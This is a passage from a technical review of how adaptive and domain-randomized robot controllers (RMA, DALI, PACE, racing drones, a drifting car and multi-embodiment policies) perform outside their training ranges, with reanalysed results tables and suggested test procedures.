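Kumar and colleagues tested RMA in simulation with a wider range for every factor than in training. The two gains in the table belong to the low-level controller that turns target joint angles into torques. The fourth column gives the largest distance a test value can fall outside the training range, as a multiple of that range's width. The last column gives the share of uniform test draws that fall inside the training range.

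| Factor | Training range | Test range | Farthest outside | Draws inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.05–4.5 | 0.04–6.0 | 0.34 | 75% |
| Position gain | 50–60 | 45–65 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Damping gain | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Payload (kg) | 0–6 | 0–7 | 0.17 | 86% |
| Center of mass (cm) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.10 | 83% |
| Motor strength | 0.90–1.10 | 0.88–1.22 | 0.60 | 59% |

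If the six factors are uniform and independent, the chance that a draw lies inside every training range is the product of the last column, about one in ten. This assumes that all 12 motors share one strength value. If each motor's strength were drawn separately, the chance would be about one in 3,300.

This is a widened box and has the problems described earlier. Many of its out-of-range values are probably easy. A quarter of the friction draws are above 4.5, where the floor is less slippery than any in training, but only one in 600 is below 0.05. Motors stronger than any in training are six times as common as motors weaker than any in training.

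The physics also changed more often in the test than in training. The program redrew the parameters with probability 0.01 per step instead of 0.004, so each set lasted about a second on average instead of 2.5 seconds. The adaptation module uses the last half second of history. At a random moment, that half second includes a change in parameters about 39% of the time in the test, compared with 18% in training. Some failures may therefore come from more frequent changes rather than from out-of-range values.

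RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, averaged over three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each. A fixed policy trained with randomization succeeded in 62.4%, and a policy that received the true physics parameters through the encoder succeeded in 76.2%. RMA thus closed about four-fifths of the gap between the other two policies. The results table doesn't include success rates inside the training ranges, so it can't be used to calculate how much each policy's success rate fell outside them.

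Two other results show the risk of relying on an estimate. With the adaptation module turned off, the RMA policy succeeded in 52.1% of episodes. A version that estimated the 17 parameters directly, instead of the eight compressed numbers, succeeded in 56.5%. Both did worse than the fixed policy.

The policy given the true parameters trained only on the narrower ranges, so it is not a reference policy either. It failed in nearly a quarter of episodes, and only a policy trained on the test ranges could show how many of those failed episodes could have been completed.

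On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues increased the payload to 12 kg, twice the maximum of the 0 to 6 kg training range. The robot and its payload together weighed only a third more than at 6 kg. The robot had to walk 3 meters, with five trials per setup, and they describe RMA's success rate at 12 kg as high. Five trials are enough to show that the controller can carry 12 kg, but too few to show how reliably.

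In the same test, with the module turned off, the robot rarely fell, but above 8 kg it stopped moving forward. A tester who counted only falls would therefore have found almost no loss in performance.

### Joint context and policy learning

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares the 2024 method, joint context and policy learning, which trains its estimator on the policy's signal, with an estimator trained to predict the next state. The tests varied one factor at a time, so there are no mixed cases. Each score is the mean of the middle half of 200 or more episodes, from ten training runs. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches an agent trained only at the factor's default value and tested under the same condition. Each pair gives the score inside the training range, then outside it.

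| Task and factor | Training values | Test values | Joint training | Next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between states | 0.007 to 0.057 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 1.05 / 1.09 | 1.04 / 1.01 |
| Pendulum, length | 0.07 to 1.58 | 0.01 to 10 | 1.01 / −0.03 | 0.47 / −0.48 |
| MountainCar, engine power | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | 0.32 / −0.12 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Ant, torso mass | 25 to 75 | 1 to 100 | 1.04 / 1.06 | 0.93 / 0.95 |

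The joint method scored higher outside the range on CartPole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but it may still have performed worse there. The agent trained at the default value sets the scale separately in each condition, so if that agent also gets worse, the joint method's score can stay level while both fail more often.

On the pendulum, joint training raised the score by about half a point both inside and outside the training range, and the gap between the two regions grew from 0.95 to 1.05. On MountainCar, joint training did worse than next-state prediction in both regions. The table compares two ways of training an estimator, so it gives little evidence of how much an estimator improves on a fixed policy.

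### DALI

Röder and colleagues tested interpolation, mixed cases and extrapolation separately. They added their estimator to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. In training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. The out-of-range values were 0.98 to 4.9 and 14.7 to 19.6 for gravity, and 0.03 to 0.15 and 0.45 to 0.6 for string length.

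The baseline with domain randomization already has a memory that lets it adapt to some extent, so the comparison measures what a separate estimator adds. Two other baselines received the true gravity and string length, one only where it processes observations and the other throughout its model. The scores are for agents that receive positions and speeds rather than images, and some were calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

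| Agent | Interpolation | Mixed | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.92–0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| DALI | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| True values, for observations only | 0.92–0.95 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| True values, throughout the model | 0.92–0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Here the estimator did narrow the gap between interpolation and extrapolation, from at least 0.72 to 0.58. But almost any improvement would have narrowed it, because all the agents were already close to the maximum inside the range and had room to improve only outside it. The gain also varied between training runs, and a randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen baseline run only somewhat more than 60% of the time.

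The estimator's benefit nearly disappeared on a simulated two-legged walker trained with the same gravity ranges and with motor strengths of 0.5 to 1.5. DALI scored 0.78 in extrapolation and domain randomization scored 0.75, while all agents scored 0.94 to 0.97 in interpolation. In the mixed cases, DALI improved on domain randomization by less than 2%.

On a third task, a four-legged walker, the best version of DALI scored 0.39 in extrapolation and domain randomization scored 0.22. But the best version differed from task to task. The version that did best on the two-legged walker scored 0.33 on the four-legged one, about the same as the better of the two agents with true values (0.32).

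In the ball task, giving agents the true values helped less than having them estimate the values. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true values overfit to the training conditions. Such an agent never received a gravity of 19.6 as input during training, whereas an estimator may turn the same situation into numbers closer to those the agent received in training. With images as input, though, an agent given the true values did best in the mixed cases of the ball task and in extrapolation on the two-legged walker.

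### Shared hypernetworks

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) covers more tasks and divides them into two kinds. In the first kind, which varies factors such as mass, friction, gravity and motor strength, one fixed policy can do reasonably well in every condition. In most tasks of the second kind, a hidden factor reverses the motors or swaps two of them, so the right action in one condition is wrong in another.

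In the scalar system, no fixed policy of the form u = −kx can cope with a reversal in the sign of b. The error shrinks only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2 when b is 1, and only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2 when b is −1. No value of k is in both ranges, but a controller that estimates b can find its sign in one step.

In one typical task, the mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and from 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 2.0 in the out-of-range tests. In CartPole, the pole length ranged from 0.3 to 0.85 in training, and from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.85 to 2.0 in the out-of-range tests. Reversed and swapped motors appeared in both training and testing, so a test with reversed motors and an out-of-range mass combines a condition that appeared in training with one that didn't. The benchmark still counts such tests as out-of-distribution. Each pair in the table gives the score inside the training range, then the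 score outside it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Fixed randomized policy | Shared hypernetwork | Policy given the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| One policy can cope | 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.58 |
| Conditions conflict | 0.44 / 0.37 | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.69 |

Estimating the physics raised scores both inside and outside the training range but didn't narrow the gap between them. Over all tasks, scores fell from inside to outside the range by 0.13 for the fixed policy and 0.16 for the shared hypernetwork. The fixed policy kept 77% of its in-range score and the hypernetwork kept 81%. On tasks that a single policy can handle, both kept 70%.

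The paper's main result, a 58% improvement over domain randomization outside the training range, comes mostly from tasks that a fixed policy can't do even inside the range. With ordinary factors such as mass and friction, the improvement is 7%. An agent with general-purpose memory and no separate estimator scored 0.79 inside the range and 0.61 outside it across all tasks, so memory alone accounts for much of the gain.

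The last column of the table shows that policies given the true values lost about as much outside the range as policies that had to estimate them. This suggests that poor estimates don't explain most of the remaining loss. Either the policies haven't learned to act well in the new conditions, or the conditions are harder for any policy. Reference policies would separate these explanations, but none of the three benchmarks included any.

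Only the ball task clearly narrowed the gap between performance inside and outside the training range. On the pendulum and with shared hypernetworks, better estimation raised performance inside and outside the range by similar amounts. Testers can therefore expect an adaptive controller to perform better inside the range, but shouldn't assume that its performance drops less outside it.

Two earlier methods adapt controller settings or simulator parameters rather than an input to a policy network. *OCCAM* (Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor, 2024) adjusts the controller as the robot runs, and its tests included 15 parameter sets outside the training range. *AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the simulator according to how well the policy performs on the target task, and its tests included four out-of-range cases. These tests can show that adaptation sometimes works outside the range,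 but there are too few to locate where it starts to fail when several factors vary.

### What the estimates have been observed to do

None of these papers plots the estimate against the true value both inside and outside the training range, which would directly distinguish saturation from the alternatives. RMA's published traces cover a 5 kg load, which is inside the range, and an oily patch of unknown friction. In both, parts of the estimate changed soon after the disturbance and stayed changed while the robot walked on. The robot could have succeeded with 12 kg whether its estimate saturated, matched a similar in-range condition, or continued past the edge of the range.

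On the pendulum, the policy scored no better than random actions outside the training range, but indirect evidence suggests that its estimate of the physics stayed informative there. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained a separate model to recover the true factor from the estimate. On MountainCar and Ant, this model's squared errors are larger than the variance of the training values, so they were probably measured on the wider set of test values. If the same is true of the pendulum, the mean squared error of 0.0008 means that the estimate clearly distinguished lengths of 2.15, 4.64 and 10, all above the training maximum of 1.58. An estimate that saturated would have been nearly the same for all three lengths.

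By contrast, the policy for the four-legged Ant did well outside the training range by the paper's measure, even though the model's estimate of torso mass seems to have contained almost no usable information. The estimate's mean squared error was 1,108, while guessing the average of the test masses every time would have given about 991. The policy may have done well because its gait suited a wide range of masses.

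The shared-hypernetwork study measured how much information its estimates contained in out-of-range tests. On CartPole and a two-joint arm, the estimates identified reversed motors almost perfectly even when the pole or arm length was outside its training range, so completely arbitrary estimates are unlikely in those mixed cases. The estimates also contained some information about length, but that doesn't rule out saturation. The test lengths lay on both sides of the training range, so an estimate that stuck at one edge for short poles and at the other for long ones would still differ between the two.

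So there is some evidence against arbitrary estimates and, on the pendulum, against saturation. No one has tested whether an estimate matches a similar in-range condition, though DALI's eight numbers suggest how it could happen. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential one, the imagined ball moved as if gravity were stronger and the string shorter. Both changes speed up the swing, whose timing depends on the ratio of gravity to string length. A gravity of 19.6 and a string length of 0.6 are both outside their training ranges, but their ratio is almost exactly that of the default values, 9.81 and 0.3.

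### Separating a bad estimate from a bad response

A few simulation runs can show which of these happens in RMA. The tester raises the payload from 0 to 12 kg in small steps, holds everything else constant and records the average estimate at each payload. If the estimate's eight numbers stop changing near 6 kg, the estimate saturates. If they jump between neighboring payloads or repeated runs, it has become arbitrary. If they move toward the values for a lighter load with weaker motors, it has matched a familiar condition.

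At a payload where the robot starts to fall, the tester can then replace the module's estimate with the encoder's output for the true payload in one run, and with a constant, the average estimate for 6 kg, in another. If the robot walks with either replacement but falls with the module's own estimate, the estimator is causing the falls. If it falls with all three estimates, the problem is more likely the policy or the task, and a reference policy trained at that payload can help determine which.

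These runs should keep the physics constant within each episode. A second set should add the payload while the robot is walking, because for the next half second the module's window still contains steps from before the change. A controller that can carry 8 kg from the start may fall when the same load is added mid-stride, and averaging the two sets would hide this difference.

For methods that predict the next state, testers can also measure the prediction error. In the scalar system, a controller whose estimate of motor strength is stuck at 1.2 predicts that its command will reduce an error of 1 to 0. If the true strength is 1.5, the next error is −0.3. This mismatch appears after one step and at a strength well below the failure boundary of 2.2, so a rising prediction error can warn of unfamiliar physics while the robot still walks well. It gives no warning when an out-of-range combination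 of physical parameters produces the same movements as a familiar one, but then the policy's usual response should work too.

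## Results from walking robots, drones and cars

The benchmarks for adaptive controllers mostly used simple simulated tasks. Since 2025, several groups have also tested controllers outside their training ranges on a humanoid, a two-legged robot, quadrupeds, racing drones and a drifting car. Some test values lay a twentieth of the training range's width outside it, and others as far as ten widths.

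### A humanoid with ranges widened by a tenth

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies in three ways for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Standard domain randomization varied friction, link masses, joint damping, motor strength, delay and several other factors. Random force injection replaced most of these factors with random forces. Their own method adds torques that a small neural network computes from the robot's state. This network is never trained and gets new random weights in each episode, so the added torques follow a different rule each time.

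For each method, 2,048 simulated robots walked for 20 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s, once with the standard policy's training ranges and once with those ranges widened by 10%.

| Training method | Success, training ranges | Success, widened ranges | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% | 120, then 216 |
| Random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% | 362, then 452 |
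| Network-generated torques | 99.7% | 98.4% | 6, then 33 |

All three drops are larger than three standard errors, so luck in the test episodes doesn't explain them. But only one rate is reported per method, without the spread between training runs. The network-torque policy had the smallest drop in percentage points but the largest relative increase in failures, failing five and a half times as often with the wider ranges.

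Only the standard policy moves from inside its training range to outside it between the two columns. The other two methods never varied friction, link mass or joint damping in training, so they were outside their training conditions in both columns. The 99.7% is therefore more impressive than it looks, because it shows that a policy trained on nominal masses and varied torques can cope with masses up to 40% off nominal.

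The test widened the training ranges, so many of its episodes still fell inside them. How many depends on the friction range, which the paper reports inconsistently. The main text gives the tested friction as 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal and calls this well outside the training bounds, but the table of training ranges lists 0.6 to 1.4. Appendix D gives 0.4 to 1.85 for the same test. Friction never left its training range if the main text is right, but if Appendix D is right, it did so in 45% of draws, by up to 0.56 times that range's width. Appendix D also lists joint controller gains of 0.45 to 1.55 times nominal, although a 10% extension of the training range it describes could reach at most 0.835 to 1.165.

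By a rough calculation, 62% of the widened episodes stay inside all five training ranges if link mass, motor inertia, damping, motor strength and delay are each drawn once and independently. Appendix D's friction range lowers that to 34%. If the standard policy kept its 94.1% success in the episodes that stayed inside, it succeeded in about 82% of the others with the main text's friction range, or 87% with Appendix D's. Both are lower than the published 89.5% for all widened episodes, but neither suggests that success drops sharply just outside the training ranges.

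Performance can also drop sharply while every factor is still within its training range. Cha and colleagues set joint damping and joint friction to the upper limits of randomization and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. The standard policy slowed from 0.42 to 0.17 m/s, a loss of 60%. The policy trained with random forces slowed from 0.72 to 0.63 m/s, and the one trained with network torques from 0.83 to 0.72 m/s. When they added springs to the joints, which no policy had trained with, the standard policy stopped making progress.

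The 0.42 m/s baseline is doubtful because the same paper reports a root-mean-square speed error of 0.20 m/s for the standard policy at the same command under nominal conditions. A policy that averages 0.42 m/s falls 0.38 m/s short of the command, and its root-mean-square error can't be smaller than that. If the 0.20 m/s error is right, the nominal speed was at least 0.60 m/s and the loss at the limits was even larger. Joint friction also isn't in the table of training ranges, so this may not be purely a test at the edge of those ranges.

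Standard randomization was compared at three range widths. Masses and friction varied between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal in the narrow setting, 0.6 and 1.4 in the reference setting, and 0.4 and 1.6 in the wide setting, and the other ranges widened in a similar way. The narrow setting had the largest forward speed error even with nominal physics, at 0.35 m/s, compared with 0.20 for reference and 0.27 for wide. This may be because these policies trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and the speed tests ran in another, MuJoCo.

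Nominal mass and friction lie in the middle of all three ranges, so the narrow policy should have done best. It did worst, probably because MuJoCo computes contacts and joint forces differently, and no setting of the factors removes that difference. Sideways and turning errors were similar for all three ranges, so the choice of range mattered a good deal for only one kind of motion, which a single overall score would have hidden.

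On a laboratory floor, the real robot followed commands about equally well with all three methods. Cha and colleagues then fitted different feet that added 3 kg each, mounted extra batteries and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with standard randomization fell, some of those trained with random forces got across, and all those trained with network torques did. Each method had about three training runs. Because the load and the mat changed together, it's unclear from this test whether the extra mass alone would have made the robot fall.

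### A quadruped with payloads of 5, 8 and 11 kg

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how the loss grows in *PACE*, by testing one factor at three values. Their quadruped, the Lite3, weighs about 12 kg, and training changed its body's mass by −1 to +3 kg. In simulation, they commanded a speed of 1 m/s and measured the root-mean-square velocity error, which is 1 for a robot that stands still. The first column of results is for motors at 80% strength, the lower limit in training, and is a rough reference for performance at an edge.

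| Controller | Motors at 80% | 5 kg (0.5 widths outside) | 8 kg (1.25 widths) | 11 kg (2 widths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive baseline | 0.353 | 0.398 | 0.443 | 0.476 |
| HIMLOCO, another adaptive method | 0.176 | 0.193 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| PACE, torque correction only | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| PACE | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.174 | 0.194 |

The controllers degraded gracefully within the range tested. Between 5 and 11 kg, the baseline's and PACE's errors each rose by 20%. HIMLOCO's error fell slightly between 8 and 11 kg, which suggests that differences of about 0.02 are noise. None of the four controllers reached a failure boundary, so it is unclear from this test whether the error would have kept rising slowly at 13 or 15 kg or jumped.

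PACE estimates the load with a formula instead of a trained network. The program compares the motion of the joints with what a simplified model of the unloaded robot predicts, and treats the difference as an unknown extra torque τ on each joint. The estimate then moves toward the true value at a rate proportional to the remaining error:

$$\frac{d\hat\tau}{dt} = L\,(\tau-\hat\tau)$$

With L set to 1 per second, the estimate captures 63% of a sudden, lasting change after one second and 95% after three. The formula doesn't depend on the training range, so the estimate can't saturate at 3 kg as a trained estimator's might. The controller subtracts the estimated torque from the motor commands, which also needs no training. With this correction alone, the error rose by 0.027 between 5 and 11 kg, compared with 0.078 for the baseline.

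The full version also gives the estimate to the policy, which had never received values corresponding to 11 kg. This version's error was lower at every payload and rose by about the same amount, so the unfamiliar input did not visibly harm performance.

The real Lite3 carried 11.5 kg, which is slightly more than two widths outside the training range and about twice as far out as RMA's 12 kg test. The difference is smaller when measured by total weight. The loaded Lite3 was about 57% heavier than at its training limit, while RMA's robot was a third heavier than at its own.

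The same controllers also had to follow a command of 2 m/s after training on speeds between −1 and 1 m/s. That is half a width outside the range, as far as the 5 kg payload was outside its own. PACE kept walking with a median forward error of 0.11 m/s. The baseline fell repeatedly at the start of the test, although it had carried 11 kg with only a modest increase in error. This fits Lee's warning about unfamiliar goals, and it means that a good result for payload doesn't carry over to other quantities.

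### A biped at 15 kg and on a slippery floor

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested larger payloads and lower friction on TRON 1, a two-legged robot with pointed feet that weighs about 19 kg. One policy was trained on narrow ranges, with payloads of −1 to 3 kg and friction of 0.4 to 1.2. The tests used either a 15 kg payload or a friction of 0.25. The payload is above the training maximum by three times the width of the training range, and it makes the loaded robot 55% heavier than it was at that maximum. The friction value is below the training minimum by only 0.19 times the width of its range.

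The researchers trained two other policies on payloads up to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5, a wide range that includes both test conditions. One used ordinary randomization and the other RMA. They trained a fourth policy on a payload and a friction value they had estimated from recorded motion, and a fifth, using their own method, on data from the test condition itself.

A simulated robot walked for 1,000 seconds under each policy, with a new speed command every 10 seconds, which gives 100 segments per policy. The table shows the share of segments without a failure, averaged over three training runs.

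| Policy | 15 kg payload | Friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Wide range with RMA | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Trained on estimated values | 96.0% | 0% |
| Adapted with data from the test condition | 97.3% | 98.7% |

With the 15 kg payload, the narrow-range policy fell backward almost at once, evidently because its posture or gait didn't suit the load. Dai and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of torque, but the adapted policy carried the same load with a lower average torque, 28.2 newton-meters against 31.3, so the motors were strong enough. The last two policies serve as reference policies for the payload and show that the task was possible.

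For all the policies except the adapted one, the simulator also changed, from Isaac Sim to MuJoCo. The paper gives no score for the narrow-range policy in MuJoCo with an ordinary payload and floor, so the new simulator may have caused some of that policy's failures. The change can't have done much harm in general, because the policy trained on estimated values scored 96% with the payload and RMA scored 94.7% on the slippery floor. A policy trained on a narrow range might still be more sensitive to a change of simulator, as TOCABI's seems to have been.

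The wide-range policy scored 0% for a different reason. Both test conditions were inside its training range and it didn't fall, but it bent its legs so far that it walked on its knees, which lowers the center of mass and makes the robot steadier. Dai and colleagues required upright walking, so they counted every segment as a failure. Counting only falls would have hidden this problem, as with the RMA robot that stopped moving forward.

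RMA trained on the same wide range and stayed upright, so the width of the range alone didn't force the robot onto its knees. But RMA's success rate with the payload had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs. With 100 segments per run, the three success rates must have been either 42%, 75% and 93% or 47%, 65% and 98%. A team that trained only once could therefore have concluded either that RMA nearly solves the task or that it fails more often than not.

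Friction caused far more trouble than payload relative to how far each was outside the training range. The narrow-range policy failed nearly half of its segments when friction was outside the range by less than a fifth of the range's width, which fits the slip threshold described earlier. Each segment had its own command, and fast or turning steps need more grip than slow ones, so the success rate near 50% may be an average over several sharp thresholds. Grouping success rates by command would test this explanation.

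The policy trained on estimated values used a friction of 0.89, when the actual value was 0.25. It failed in every segment on the slippery floor, while the policy trained on a range of 0.4 to 1.2 got through more than half. Neither had trained on a floor that slippery, so randomization seems to have helped beyond the limits of its range, although the policies may have differed in other ways too.

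Dai and colleagues ran five trials per condition on the real robot. The narrow-range policy failed every trial with the payload and on an oil-coated plastic sheet. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oil. If adaptation made no difference, results this lopsided would occur about once in 42 experiments for the payload and once in 252 for the oil. The improvement is therefore probably real, but five trials per condition are too few to estimate the adapted policy's reliability precisely.

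The adapted policy needed about 30 minutes of recorded motion under the test condition. The researchers used this recording to correct a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, then trained the policy inside that network instead of a simulator. Such a network can mislead testers who use it to predict failures. When trained on data from only one policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that in fact collapsed immediately. Training on data from many different policies largely fixed this. Long predictions were also unreliable. On the slippery floor, policies trained on predicted sequences of 2 seconds succeeded in 93.6% of test runs, compared with 12.6% for sequences of 20 seconds.

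### Racing drones on the wrong airframe

Switching a drone's airframe changes many factors at once. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained fixed policies to control two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. After measuring each drone's physical parameters, they trained four specialized policies for it, varying every parameter by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% around its measured value. They also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones.

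In simulation, each specialized policy flew 1,000 episodes on each drone. No specialized policy crashed in more than 2% of episodes on its own drone, but on the other drone they crashed in 99.8% to 100% of episodes, even with 30% randomization. The general policy crashed in 5.4% of episodes on the 3-inch drone and 1.2% on the 5-inch one. A single fixed policy can therefore fly both, and the specialized ones failed because of what they had trained on.

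Ferede and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of overlap between the two drones' training ranges. The ranges don't overlap for thrust and pitch response, but they do for some other parameters. The table shows how far each drone lies outside the range of the other drone's 30% policy. Pitch and roll response have a separate value for each of the four motors.

| Parameter | 3-inch drone | 5-inch drone | 3-inch policy on the 5-inch drone | 5-inch policy on the 3-inch drone |
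|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | 14.3 | 27.1 | 0.99 widths | 0.29 widths |
| Pitch response | 196–280 | 548–640 | 1.1–3.3 widths | 0.32–0.66 widths |
| Top motor speed (rad/s) | 4,888 | 3,296 | 0.04 widths | 0.31 widths |
| Roll response | 479–650 | 691–724 | 0–0.35 widths | 0–0.06 widths |

The 5-inch policy is more informative. It crashed in 0.1% of runs on its own drone and 100% on another drone, even though no parameter of that second drone was as much as 0.7 range widths outside the training range. At 11 kg, the Lite3's payload was three times as far outside its range, yet the robot's tracking got only modestly worse. But the drone had several parameters outside their ranges at once, it was racing through gates 1.5 meters wide, and its policy could not estimate the new physics.

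Results from only two drones can't show whether the crash rate rose gradually or suddenly. Researchers could test this in simulation by changing all the parameters together, in small steps, from one drone's values to the other's. For the 5-inch policy with 30% randomization, this path leaves the training range 43% of the way along. The policy's performance must collapse somewhere between the two drones, and perhaps twenty test points would be enough to find where.

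The crash rate was already at its maximum, so flight time is a better measure of whether wider randomization helped. The 3-inch policies flew the 5-inch drone for an average of 0.9 seconds without randomization and 2.0 seconds with 30% randomization. There was no clear trend when the 5-inch policies flew the 3-inch drone. Some of these crashes may have been missed gates, which also end an episode.

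Ferede and colleagues flew each specialized policy only on the real drone it was trained for, in three 12-second flights. The policies trained without randomization passed between 5 and 13 gates, although they had passed 46 to 60 in simulation. Apparently, even carefully measured parameters were not accurate enough for training without randomization. Policies trained with 10% randomization passed 38 or 39 gates on the 3-inch drone and 46 or 47 on the 5-inch one. More randomization narrowed the gap between real and simulated scores, mainly by making the simulated flights slower.

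The three flights also tested the effect of a draining battery, which the simulator left out. The battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty by the third, but the scores of the policies trained with randomization changed by only about 2% or less. Leaving an effect out of the simulator therefore doesn't have to hurt performance, at least over short flights.

The general policy flew both real drones. In simulation, it performed worse on the 3-inch drone, whose pitch response is near the lower limit of the general training range and whose top motor speed is near the upper limit. Sparser training near the edges of the range could explain this, but the smaller drone also has only about half the larger one's thrust-to-weight ratio and may be harder to fly. Giving the general policy its past actions, past states or even the true parameters did not clearly improve it within the same training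 time.

### A drifting car on unfamiliar tires

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, went further outside the training range than anyone else in this group, using a one-tenth-scale car that slides sideways around bends. Their simulator calculates the force on a tire from its slip, using a standard formula with three parameters. B sets how quickly the force builds up, C sets the shape of the force curve, and D sets the maximum force.

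| Tire parameter | Training range | Test range | Farthest outside | Draws inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8–1.0 | 0.2–3.0 | 10 widths | 7% |
| C | 2.0–2.5 | 1.5–3.0 | 1 width | 33% |
| D | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2–0.5 | 1 width | 33% |

If the three draws are uniform and independent, only one test in 126 has all of them inside their training ranges, and 41% have all three outside. Unlike the humanoid's widened box, this test therefore consists almost entirely of extrapolation. The differences are physically large as well. In the usual form of the formula, the force is

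$$F = D\,\sin\big(C\arctan(Bs)\big)$$

where s is the slip. In the middle of the training ranges, a slip of 1 gives practically the full force D. With B at 3 and everything else unchanged, the same slip gives only a third of it.

The policy completed 75 of 100 figure-eight courses under stronger random disturbances than in training. Zhou and colleagues don't report its success rate within the training ranges, so the drop can't be calculated. They did retrain the policy with one kind of randomization removed each time.

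| Training | Success in the broad test |
|---|---|
| Full randomization | 75% |
| Fixed tire parameters | 73% |
| Without varied starting states | 46% |
| Without random disturbances | 80% |
| Without varied courses | 73% |

Randomizing the tires had no detectable effect on performance on unfamiliar tires. The difference was two points, with a standard error of about six. Starting states mattered much more. They made a 29-point difference, which is too large to come from the choice of test episodes, although another training run of each kind might have changed it somewhat.

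Training from many initial speeds and slide angles may help with unfamiliar tires because it exposes the policy to more of the slides those tires cause, even if the tires never change during training. The policy receives the car's speed, slide angle and distance from the course, but not the tire parameters, so unfamiliar tires probably cause trouble mainly by taking the car into slides that the policy has never had to correct. A team that wants its controller to work outside the training range may therefore gain more from varying the robot's starting state than from widening the range of a physical factor.

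In the simulated test with a broader range of tire parameters, the policy trained without random disturbances had the highest success rate, though its lead over the one trained with full randomization was within the margin of error. Only the policy trained with full randomization worked on the real car. The disturbances probably stood in for effects that the simulator lacks, and a test that only broadens the tire parameters can't measure those effects.

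### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

A policy can also train on many different robots and then control a new one. It receives a description of the robot's body, such as the position, mass and torque limit of each part, along with the usual observations. Distance outside the training range is then hard to define, because bodies differ in dozens of parameters and in how many legs and joints they have.

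Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, collected 50 simulated robots, including 15 quadrupeds and 23 humanoids. During training, they also varied the robots' sizes, masses, joint positions and other properties, producing up to 10 million different bodies. To test the policy on an unfamiliar robot, they trained it on 49 robots and tested it on the one left out.

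The policy worked well on both quadrupeds, each left out of training in turn, including one with a spine joint that no training robot had. Both real quadrupeds walked reliably, even when people pushed them and pulled on their legs. Results for the three humanoids were clearly worse. The real Booster T1 walked forward and sideways, but it often fell when turning or walking backward. The policy was too unstable to try on the real Unitree H1. A version trained on all 50 robots made the H1 walk in every direction, so the robot was capable of the task. The paper gives no trial counts for the real robots.

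Quadrupeds did better than humanoids even though the training set had fewer of them. This suggests that a body's tolerance for error matters more than the number of similar bodies in the training set. A quadruped that places a foot slightly wrong usually has other feet to stand on, while the same mistake can tip a humanoid over.

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained on quadrupeds weighing 11 to 52 kg and tested two outside that range, the 70 kg B2 and the 2.5 kg Solo12. The B2 tracked its commanded speed with an error of 0.12 m/s, lower than the error for any familiar robot in the same table. The Solo12's error was 0.25 m/s, higher than for most familiar quadrupeds but lower than for one of them.

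In kilograms, the B2 is farther outside the range, at 0.44 range widths compared with 0.21 for the Solo12. On a logarithmic scale, the Solo12 is farther outside, at 0.95 widths compared with 0.19 for the B2. The logarithmic distances fit the errors better, which makes sense because a robot's behavior depends more on ratios of mass than on differences. However, two robots are too few to establish this, and commands of up to 2 m/s are also harder for a small robot to follow.

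Oh and colleagues also removed or locked single legs. In one comparison, training included the quadruped Raibo1 without its left hind leg, and the test removed the right hind leg instead. The speed error was 0.19 m/s with the left hind leg missing and 0.48 m/s with the right hind leg missing. If the robot is symmetrical, these two bodies are mirror images and equally hard to control, so almost all of the difference must come from what the policy had learned.

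In real trials on a 50-meter outdoor route, familiar three-legged versions of the robot succeeded in all 20 trials and an unfamiliar one in 7 of 10. If the true success rates were equal, all three failures would fall among the ten trials of the unfamiliar version only about 3% of the time. The robot failed when it didn't lift its swinging foot high enough and the foot caught on branches or raised edges. It usually recovered from slips, so a test on smooth but slippery ground might have shown no drop in success.

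The comparison also included URMA, the predecessor of Bohlinger and Peters' PolyMorph, trained under the same conditions. URMA followed speed commands more closely than PolyMorph on two of the four familiar robots listed and equally closely on a third. But URMA failed during the evaluation on two of the four unfamiliar robots, while PolyMorph completed it on all four. URMA's speed error on another unfamiliar robot, the quadruped Laikago, was only 0.13 m/s, so a tester who had seen only that result and those on familiar robots would not have expected the failures.

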